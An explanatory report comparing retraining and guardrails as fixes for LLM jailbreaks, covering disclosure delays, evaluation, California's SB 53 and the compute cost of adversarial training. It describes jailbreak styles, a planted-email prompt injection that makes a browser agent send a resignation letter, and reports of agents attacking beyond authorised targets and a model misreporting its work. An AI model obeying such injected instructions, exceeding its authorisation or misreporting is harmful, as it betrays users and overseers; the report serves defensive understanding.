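# Fixing LLM jailbreaks: the cost, delay and side effects of retraining, compared with guardrails

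## What is a jailbreak, and where can it be fixed?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a large language model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A large language model is a program that writes text a fragment at a time, and its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. As safeguards, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to decline some requests, for instance for help with weapons or malicious software, and put further checks around the model.

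When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer can train the model further, which changes its weights, or add or adjust a guardrail. A guardrail is any safeguard outside the main model's weights, such as a filter on requests or a limit on the software the model can operate. The choice affects how much the fix costs and how long it takes, and a bad choice can harm behaviour unrelated to the jailbreak.

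Jailbreaks take many forms. Kumari's *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026, describes users who ask the model to play a character free of the usual rules, disguise a request with odd spellings or a translation, or start with innocent questions and drift towards the forbidden one. Jailbreaks also differ in what they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about restoring one of its models after a suspension, separates minor jailbreaks, which unlock something the safeguards block only out of caution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, so developers have to expect to make repairs regularly.

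### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Simon Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that he kept seeing it applied to jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user wants the forbidden output. In a typical prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the model reads them while doing a task for someone else. Suppose a recruiter asks an assistant to summarise job applications, and one application contains a hidden instruction to praise the candidate. The recruiter has done nothing wrong, and a filter for weapons chemistry would not block the answer, because it contains nothing dangerous.

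Willison himself defines prompt injection a little more broadly, as any attack that works because an application joins its developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text, whether from the user or a document. He says an attack that doesn't involve this joining isn't prompt injection.

The weakness behind prompt injection matters for jailbreaks too. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that current language models enforce no security boundary within a prompt. The application's instructions and a stranger's text reach the model as one stream. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, has separate benchmarks for jailbreaks and prompt injection, and a model that scores well on one may not score well on the other.

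### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a software firm sells a coding assistant that runs on another company's model. A customer pastes in a program and asks the assistant to find security flaws in it. The customer may own the program and want to fix the flaws, or may plan to exploit them, and the request could be worded the same way in both cases.

The firm's software places a system prompt before the customer's question. This is a block of standing instructions that might tell the assistant to keep to programming and to decline requests about other people's systems. The firm can rewrite it at any time without retraining the model. But the system prompt can only steer the model, not force it to comply, because it sits in the same stream of text as the customer's message, with no enforced boundary between them.

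The input classifier comes next. It is a smaller model that judges the request and can block it. Wang, Ji and colleagues call this the pre-processing stage in *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails. The developer can make a classifier by training a small model on examples of safe and unsafe text, or by asking a general language model whether a text is harmful. The firm can also add its own classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two free models that judge content against a written policy. A company can change what counts as a violation by editing the policy, without training a model.

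Someone also has to decide how readily the classifier should block requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". The customer's question about security flaws falls close to that margin. In a later post on the same model, Anthropic classes finding flaws that other models can already find as "low-risk dual use", meaning work that mostly helps defenders but could help attackers. It says it still blocks a large fraction of requests in that category. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and falls back to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of refusing.

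If the request passes, the main model reads it and begins to answer. Whether the model helps or declines depends on its training, and changing that behavior means changing its weights. A guardrail can still run alongside the model at this stage. One example is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in its guide *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that probes add almost no delay and that developers can often retrain them quickly, though each new version of the main model generally needs a new probe.

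An output classifier then checks the answer. It can check while the model is still writing and cut the text off partway, which helps when an innocent-looking question leads to an answer that looks harmful.

Some assistants can also use tools to run code, search files or send messages. The firm can take a tool away, require a person's approval for certain actions, or confine the model to a sandbox, a sealed environment with little or no network access. These limits reduce what a jailbroken model can do, but they don't make the model harder to jailbreak. They can also fail. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the incident as a reason not to rely on sandboxing alone.

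The last option is monitoring, in which the developer stores conversations and later searches them for patterns that no single request reveals, such as a forbidden task that a user has split across several accounts. This happens too late to stop the original answer, but the developer can still close an account or use what it finds as examples for the next version of a classifier. Other users lose some privacy because their conversations are stored too.

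| Where | What someone can change | Who can change it | Do the main model's weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The wording | The developer in its own products; a company building on the model; a user of open weights | No |
| Input and output classifiers | The policy, the threshold, the training examples, the response to a flag | The developer for its own; a building company or a user of open weights for any they add | No |
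| Main model | The weights | The developer; a user of open weights; a building company only if the developer offers a fine-tuning service | Yes |
| Tools | Permissions, sandbox, human approval | Whoever connects the tools | No |
| Monitoring | What the log keeps, what reviewers look for, which accounts stay open | Whoever runs the service | No |

Developers call this stacking of imperfect safeguards "defence in depth". Much of it lies outside the weights. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards and released Mythos 5, with fewer, to a small group of trusted partners.

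When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines without the developer's classifiers and monitoring. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* quotes Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, on companies that host such a model themselves: "you want to know that by default, it has reasonable alignment built in". Users can also train the safeguards away, and the Frontier Model Forum says a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough. A developer that finds a jailbreak after release can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies people already have.

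### How a model learns to refuse

Training happens in two broad stages. The first, pre-training, adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. The model gets most of its knowledge from this stage, including knowledge the developer doesn't want it to share. The developer can remove only some of that knowledge by filtering the text beforehand, because the biology used to design vaccines overlaps with the biology used to alter pathogens.

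After pre-training, a model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. It learns to refuse in post-training. The developer first fine-tunes it on sample requests paired with good answers, some of which are refusals. Each example shifts the weights slightly, making similar answers to similar requests more likely. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or another AI system judge which are better, and further training makes the better kind more frequent.

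Safety training gives the model a fairly strong tendency to decline requests that resemble those in the training examples. The model does not check requests against a list of banned topics. It still has the knowledge from pre-training, and the Frontier Model Forum describes current safety training as changing surface behaviour while leaving the underlying capabilities alone. A jailbreak gets access to those capabilities by putting the request in a form that the examples did not cover. The developer can add that form to the examples, but if it takes this training too far, the model also starts to decline harmless requests, such as ordinary medical questions.

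### Attack success rate, over-refusal and false positives

Suppose a tester sends a system 100 jailbreak attempts. Without a guardrail, the main model gives the forbidden output in 20 of them, so the attack success rate is 20%. The developer then adds an input classifier, which blocks 15 of those 20, and the rate falls to 5%.

The classifier also flags 30 of the 1,000 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 3%. The other 970 reach the main model, which declines 20 of them, an over-refusal rate of about 2%. In all, 50 harmless requests don't get the main model's help. The two errors affect users in much the same way, but the developer can reduce false positives by adjusting the classifier, and can often reduce over-refusal only by training the main model. In a service with a million harmless requests a day, one more percentage point of false positives means another 10,000 blocked requests.

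Wang and colleagues put the condition for a successful attack on a guarded system formally. For a prompt *P*, a response *R* and a harmful goal *G*, with a guardrail that inspects the prompt, the attack succeeds when

Assess(guardrail, *P*) = allow and Judge(*R*, *G*) = True.

The attacker has to get past both the guardrail and the main model with the same prompt. A judge, which is itself a classifier, decides whether the response actually serves the harmful goal. Two testers who use different judges can therefore report different success rates for the same system.

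Whether breaks are counted per attempt or per attacker matters at least as much, because a low rate per attempt is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, participants sent 5.7 million messages to a range of models and broke the safeguards with 2.8% of them, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. The rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

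Any of these figures can mislead without its counterpart, since a system that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 hostile prompts, pairs each one with a harmless prompt so that it also measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

### Three meanings of "retraining"

News reports and company statements use "retraining" for three quite different jobs.

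A patch fine-tune briefly trains the deployed model further on examples of one fault. For a jailbreak, these would be prompts that use it, each paired with a refusal, usually mixed with some ordinary requests so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

A new post-training run is a much larger job. The developer goes back to an earlier state of the model, often the one that came out of pre-training, and repeats the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with the new examples included. Other improvements normally go into the same run, so the new model differs from the old one in many ways besides the fix. Either job can include adversarial training, in which the developer generates new attacks against the model during training.

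Retraining a classifier leaves the main model unchanged. Anthropic did this in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. The classifier can't make Fable 5 write worse code in reply to requests that get through, whereas a patch fine-tune or a new post-training run can, because it changes the weights that produce all of the model's answers.

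### Why a weight update is not a software patch

A security hole in ordinary software is usually in a specific place, such as a function that lacks a check. A programmer can edit those lines, and a colleague can read the change and reason about what else it affects. A language model's weights contain no line of code, such as a rule to comply if the request is part of a story, that a programmer could edit in the same way. Both the fault and everything the model does well result from its training as a whole.

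Security researchers recognized that models are hard to fix before chatbots were in wide use. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) reported on a July 2022 workshop on machine learning in general, including image and voice recognition. They wrote that "patching" a model might require costly retraining or might not be feasible at all, and that retraining could make the model worse on inputs unrelated to an attack. They also distinguished the AI model, meaning the trained parameters alone, from the AI system, meaning the model with all the software and hardware around it. If a model couldn't be fully repaired, they expected its owners to keep it online with known weaknesses and focus on limiting the damage.

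Anthropic's new classifier fits that description fairly well, since it screens text without removing the behaviour from the main model. Like the main model, a classifier is a set of trained weights with no line of code to edit, and retraining it can have surprising results. But it only decides whether to let a text through, so it can make two kinds of mistake, allowing a harmful text or blocking a harmless one, and the developer can count both. The main model uses the same weights to refuse requests, write code, translate contracts and answer medical questions. After an update, the developer can't tell from the changed weights which of these abilities have been affected, and has to run the new model on many prompts and compare its answers with the old model's.

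## Why can a retrained fix take weeks to reach users?

Someone first has to receive the jailbreak report, reproduce the jailbreak and find out why it works. The developer then builds training examples, trains the model, tests it, compares it with the old one, tries to jailbreak it again and releases it. Customers who built on the old version also have to move to the new one. No developer seems to have published dates for all of these stages in a single case, but the available dates show delays ranging from days to months.

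### Reaching someone who can fix it

The delay can begin before the developer knows about a jailbreak. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. When he and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, described the case in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* in August 2026, he had still received only an automated response. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, excludes problems with model behaviour from its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and directs reports of such problems to the email address he used.

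Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products. A user can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form saying that it broke the law, but neither option has room to describe the method that produced the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a researcher must first be accepted into the company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. For other findings, Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have often had to contact someone they knew on the right team.

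The agreements can also slow fixes at other companies. The same jailbreak may work on several developers' models, but it may be unclear whether a researcher who has reported it to one developer is allowed to tell the others. Anthropic has dropped this restriction for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its new unpaid programme lets researchers report the same finding elsewhere.

A researcher who reaches the right person at a developer still can't be sure when the fix will arrive. Gleave's organisation tests models for several leading developers before release, and he says they listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. He and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, notify every affected developer at once and publish how long each takes to respond. They would base it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports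 of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Both men find jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better treatment of people who do, but much of their argument relies on the companies' own published rules.

### From a working jailbreak to a trained model

Once the report reaches the right team, the engineers have to reproduce the jailbreak. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one screenshot doesn't show how often the technique works. The engineers also have to find out which safeguard failed. If a classifier should have blocked the request but didn't, retraining the main model may be unnecessary.

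If the main model is at fault, the engineers look for the kind of request that its training examples failed to cover. They then write or generate variations on the attack as new training examples, because if the model learned to refuse only the reported wording, the attacker could rephrase it.

Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) set out to develop such defences, and built a benchmark that measures how well a defence resists various jailbreak strategies after adapting to a few observed attacks. Their work gives good reason to doubt that collecting examples must take months, but it doesn't show how long a developer needs to train and test a large main model.

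The developer's training calendar can add a longer wait. Suppose a company begins a post-training run on 1 March, and a researcher reports a jailbreak on 20 March. By the time the engineers understand the fault in mid-April, the model has finished learning from sample answers and moved on to reinforcement learning. They could add examples to the rest of the run, start again and lose six weeks of work, or finish the run and then apply a patch fine-tune. If they do none of these, the company releases the model in June with the fault, and the fix waits for the next run. OpenAI had a similar problem with a harmless fault when it began training GPT-5.5 before it had found out why its models kept mentioning goblins.

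The time between models varies a good deal. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues say in *Patching LLMs Like Software* (2025) that developers typically release major versions once or twice a year. Recent releases have sometimes come faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on 17 November. Even at that pace, a fix that just misses one model could take two months or more to reach users, unless the developer ships a separate update in between.

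### Testing the whole model again

After training, the developer has to check much more than the jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, has sections on jailbreaks in single prompts and longer conversations, prompt injection, answers to health questions, invented facts, and whether the model deceives users about its coding work. The report runs to 70 pages before the tests for the most dangerous capabilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, also evaluated the model.

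A new flagship model needs more testing than a model fine-tuned to patch a problem, but skipping tests after a patch is risky. Many automated tests can run at the same time, so using more computers can shorten automated testing. Red-teaming, in which people attack the system to find weaknesses, is harder to speed up because testers need time to invent new attacks. Repeating old attacks only shows whether known weaknesses have been fixed.

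Sometimes the developer has to build a new test before it can tell whether a fix worked. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 3 September announcement of the new model, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. So OpenAI had built the test and run it on a new model within two months of the attack.

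The result covered less than it seemed to. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in simulated tests, the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. A developer that had relied only on its own new test would have missed the problem.

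Testing can also stop a release altogether. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. The model was a new release rather than a jailbreak fix, and it had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people want. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor, but also less honest about what it had and hadn't done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission.

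OpenAI's next release in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, came 50 days later. Those 50 days don't measure how long retraining takes, because OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models in September after a separate incident. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in November that training had only recently resumed. But the episode shows that a fault found in the last round of tests can lead a developer to scrap a whole release. A retrained jailbreak fix that shares a release with other changes therefore has to wait if any of those changes goes wrong.

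### Release, old snapshots and downloaded copies

Developers often release a model to a few customers first, to catch problems before everyone has it. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and said paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers would get it "over the coming days". This stage can therefore be short for a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

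The law may require a report at this stage. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The report must include details such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them.

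This duty doesn't impose a waiting period, because the developer can publish the report on the day of release and doesn't need the state's approval. Companies also largely decide what "substantially modified" means. Under the law, each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A short patch fine-tune could therefore require a new report at one company but not at another. A change to a separate classifier probably doesn't require one, since the duty concerns the frontier model itself.

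The same framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and a large developer must comply with its own framework. If a company has promised a lengthy review of every substantial change, that review may delay a fix more than the transparency report does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the penalty for breaking the law at up to $1 million per violation.

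Senate Bill 53 sets deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents, but not for fixing what caused them. A developer must tell the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering an incident, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include deaths or injuries after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that a researcher demonstrates and reports would usually not qualify if no harm followed.

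Some customers stay on the old model after the fixed one is released. Developers offer snapshots, which are unchanging versions that customers can keep using after a newer model appears, because businesses don't want their products to change without warning. The firm with the coding assistant, for example, may have spent months adjusting its system prompt and checking the answers against one snapshot. It has to repeat those checks before it switches, and it may delay switching if the new model writes worse code for its purposes. Until it switches, its users can still use the old jailbreak. The developer can shorten the wait by withdrawing the snapshot early, but that could break its customers' products.

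Fixes are even harder to get to downloaded copies of open-weight models, because the developer can't recall them. Arif and colleagues, several of whom work at IBM, propose sending customers a small add-on for the model they already run. This add-on is a learned prefix, a short series of numbers that the customer's software places before every request. The developer trains the prefix to make the old model answer more like a safer one, first by imitating the safer model's answers and then by learning to prefer them to the old model's. This leaves the model's own weights unchanged. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the prefix adds only 0.003% to the number of parameters.

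They tested such prefixes against toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests on fairly small open models, and report improvements comparable to those of safer models, with little loss of fluency. A company could install a prefix to make its assistant safer without waiting for the next major version, but someone who downloaded the model to misuse it would leave the prefix out.

| Stage | Public evidence on how long it takes |
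|---|---|
| Receiving the report | No usual time found. One report to xAI went at least nine months without a personal reply |
| Reproducing the jailbreak and finding the cause | None found |
| Building training data | None found |
| Training | None found for a jailbreak fix to a leading commercial model |
| Waiting for the next model, if the fix missed the current one | 75 days from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Arif and colleagues give one or two major versions a year as typical |
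| Evaluations and fresh red-teaming | None found |
| Staged release | Days, by OpenAI's plan for GPT-6 Astra |
| Moving customers off old snapshots | Depends on the customer's own tests and on when the developer withdraws the snapshot |
| Updating downloaded copies | No limit, since each user decides |

### The Atlas browser update

A retrained fix does not always have to wait for the next big model. In October 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an "agent mode" in which the model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. Any page or email the agent reads could therefore contain a prompt injection. On 22 December the company announced that it had found a new class of these attacks and had shipped a newly trained model in response (OpenAI, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

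OpenAI found the attacks with another language model, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to attack the browser agent. The attacking model proposes a hidden instruction, and a simulator shows how the agent would react. The attacking model then receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions and revises the instruction, repeating the process several times before producing a final attack. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI expects its attacker to have an advantage over them.

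In one attack OpenAI published, the attacker plants an email with instructions to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, takes the instructions as genuine and sends the letter.

OpenAI continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, focusing on the attacks that still succeed. This training produced a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights), which OpenAI had already released to all Atlas users when it published its post. OpenAI also strengthened safeguards around the model, so the update combined retraining with guardrails.

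OpenAI doesn't say when it found the attacks, how long the training took or when it released the new checkpoint. CyberScoop's news report, *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents*, doesn't give these dates either. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026), list five versions of the browser between 13 November and 18 December, and none of the entries mentions a security update or a new model. The model probably runs on OpenAI's servers, in which case the company could replace it without releasing a new version of the browser.

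The launch on 21 October, 62 days before the announcement, gives the firmest limit on how long the fix took. If OpenAI found the attacks after the launch, discovery, training, testing and release together took less than nine weeks. But the company says it was strengthening the agent long before the launch, so it may have found them earlier. Outsiders can't tell from these dates whether the work took one week or several months.

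The update is strong evidence that a retrained fix need not wait for the next general model. OpenAI produced a checkpoint specifically for the browser agent and delivered it to everyone who used the product. But it had advantages that may not exist for other developers or other faults. It found the problem itself, so it didn't have to wait for an outside report, and its automated attacker supplied examples to train on. It also controlled the only product involved, so it could move all the users at once. A jailbreak that affects a general model, with thousands of businesses on different snapshots, would be harder to fix this way.

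### How quickly does a fix have to arrive?

How much the delay matters depends on how long an attacker needs to turn a jailbreak into serious harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build response time into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level. Their example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with a model's help. The expected harm is

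Risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* the damage if one succeeds, *f*(*t*) the distribution of time spent on an attempt, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. To find how much risk the model adds, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without it.

Safeguards lower the risk by making people spend longer to get the same help. If a person can use *Q* answers a day, an attempt that needs *r* answers takes *r*/*Q* days with an unrestricted model. Getting past the safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days, so

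*p*<sub>safeguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unrestricted</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

For example, someone who needs 60 answers and can use three a day would need 20 days with an unrestricted model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, they reach the same chance of success only after 60 days, and some people will have given up by then. A universal jailbreak that anyone can use brings *E*(*r*) close to zero and removes that protection.

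After safeguards fail, the risk takes time to rise because people still need to carry out their plans. Clymer and colleagues simulated many attempts with random starting dates, with the safeguards failing suddenly partway through. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable level. Their hypothetical developer promises to bring the risk down within one month of noticing the danger, which leaves up to two months to notice it. If a researcher's email goes unanswered for those two months, that time is used up before anyone starts on a fix.

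They call the one-month limit arbitrary, and the developer doesn't have to finish retraining in that time. The developer can also improve another safeguard or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model. A retrained fix that takes ten weeks could still be acceptable if a new classifier keeps the risk down in the meantime. Restricting access can leave users without the model, as when Fable 5 was out of service for 18 days even though Anthropic's repair was a new classifier.

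The example also assumes much faster routine repairs. The hypothetical developer adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data for the main model and its classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours. A person who found a universal jailbreak might then get only a few useful answers before it stopped working. Clymer and colleagues offer no evidence that a developer retrains and releases a large model daily. OpenAI describes its training against attacks on Atlas as continuous, but doesn't say how often it releases the retrained model.

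The three-month margin also depends on some generous assumptions, including that a published jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt harm. If it did, the risk would reach the limit sooner. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so it is useful mainly for getting developers to compare the time to a fix with the time to harm.

If a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, a one-month response would be too slow. Clymer and colleagues doubt that a developer could update its safeguards in time in such a case, and they leave the problem for future research.

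## What does retraining cost?

Musser and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching a model might require costly retraining, but the cost depends on the kind of training. A short fine-tune to patch a model needs very little computing power. The cost rises when the developer also searches for new attacks, repeats all of post-training or tests the result thoroughly. It includes staff time and delayed releases as well as computing.

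### The training run itself

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, estimate the cost of training with a standard approximation:

*C*<sub>train</sub> ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

Here *C*<sub>train</sub> counts the arithmetic operations, *N* the model's parameters, and *D* the tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. In the forward pass, the model reads each token using about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so reading all *D* tokens takes about 2*ND* operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, 4*ND*.

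Suppose a developer wants to patch a model with 70 billion parameters, and has 10,000 training examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in all. The training needs

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

A modern data-centre GPU, the kind of chip developers use for training, can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, the job takes one GPU 10,500 seconds, or about 3 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, the patch costs about $9.

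Now suppose the developer generates a new attack from each example before training on it, and each attack takes 100 steps to find. If every step needs a forward and a backward pass over the same text, the search takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 292 GPU-hours. Training brings the total to roughly 295 GPU-hours, or $885. This is about a hundred times the cost of training without the search, but still small for a company that trains large models.

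The example leaves out the time GPUs lose exchanging data, since a model of this size has to be split across many of them. The first run may also fail, or leave the model refusing too much, and the developer then has to try other settings. The formula doesn't cover writing the examples or testing the result. It also covers only learning from fixed text, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to write answers before anyone can judge them. The leading developers don't publish the size of their models, and a model with ten times as many active parameters would need ten times the computation.

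### Restoring refusals with one example

Some patches need far fewer than 10 million tokens. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired models that refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. Customers can cause this problem by accident when they adapt a model to their own task. When the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data to write database queries, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0 to 15.4%.

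They then trained the model ten times on one extra example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a short refusal. The rate went back to 0. The repair took 0.02 GPU-hours, or a little over a minute. Most of that was probably overhead, because the formula gives well under a second for so little text. The model's score on database queries stayed at 99.4, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 45.78 to 45.76.

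The same method worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, where fine-tuning had raised the rate to 12.4%. That repair used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. The method also worked on a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been deliberately trained on 100 harmful questions and answers. That training raised the rate from 1.5% to 95.5%, and one safe example brought it down to 0.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with gradients, the directions in which training examples push the model's weights. Safety examples push mostly along a few directions, which are nearly opposite to the push from harmful examples, so training on one well-chosen refusal can undo much of the damage. The researchers chose theirs from 256 candidates by optimising for a repaired model that would treat harmful requests as the original did and do the customer's task as well as the fine-tuned version.

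Fixing a new jailbreak is harder. In these experiments the model had already learned to refuse, and the repair mostly restored what it had learned. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the model refused at the start. Mistral 7B, another open model, refused poorly even before any fine-tuning, when it answered 23.6% of the harmful requests. That rose to 98.5% after training on harmful examples and fell to 16.4% after a repair with one example, slightly better than where it started.

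A new jailbreak works on the original model, so retraining has no earlier, safer behaviour to restore. Attackers can also rephrase their requests after the fix, but Zhang and colleagues' main tests used fixed lists of harmful requests, which nobody rewrote to get past the repaired model.

### Why adversarial training costs more

To prepare a model for attacks that nobody has reported yet, the developer can use adversarial training. In its general form, the developer looks for weights θ that solve

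min<sub>θ</sub> E[ max<sub>δ</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + δ), *y*) ].

Here *x* is a request, *y* the answer the developer wants, δ a change that an attacker makes to the request, and *L* a measure of how far the model's answer is from *y*. The inner part, max<sub>δ</sub>, is a search for the change that raises *L* the most, and the outer part trains the model to answer well despite that change. E is the average over all the training requests. Since the model changes as it trains, old attacks stop working and the search has to continue.

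Searching for text that jailbreaks a model is slow because words are discrete, so an attacker can't gradually adjust a phrase to make it more effective. A program has to try many replacements and run the model on each to find the best one. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2, a method that trains a model against this kind of attack. To save time, R2D2 keeps a pool of earlier attacks and continues to improve them instead of starting every search from scratch. Mazeika and colleagues called it highly efficient, but each attack still took 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes.

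A few months later, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) searched for attacks in the model's embeddings instead of in text. An embedding is the long list of numbers that a language model first turns each token into. Because these numbers can change by small amounts, a backward pass shows directly how to change them to make a harmful answer more likely. Ten such steps are enough for an attack. The result usually matches no real words, and no user could type it, but training against it also made the models more resistant to attacks in ordinary text.

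On one GPU with a 7-billion-parameter model, one weight update took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the new method, CAT, although R2D2 also used larger batches of examples. At those speeds, CAT's 780 updates would take about 42 minutes and R2D2's 2,000 would take about 870 hours. A later paper, *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025), reports only that R2D2 needs more than 100 GPU-hours for a model of this size.

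Xhonneux and colleagues report that their method needs 299 times fewer forward and backward passes overall. That figure fits CAPO, a variant of their method. For CAT, their published counts are inconsistent, and the reduction could be anywhere from about 170 to 700 times. Either version cuts a job of days or weeks to about an hour, so the exact factor hardly matters here. They lacked the computing power to test models of 70 billion parameters or more.

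The cheaper training still left models vulnerable. Dékány and colleagues attacked each model in several ways and counted a failure if any attack got the model to comply with a harmful request. The open model Zephyr-7B failed on 70% of requests when trained with CAT and 77.5% when trained with R2D2. Their own method rewrites each request in persuasive language, which takes little compute, and then adds the small numerical changes. This lowered the failure rate to 15%, with about the same training time as the purely numerical methods. Adding text attacks like those in R2D2 lowered it to 7.5% but made training eight times more expensive, which they considered too much.

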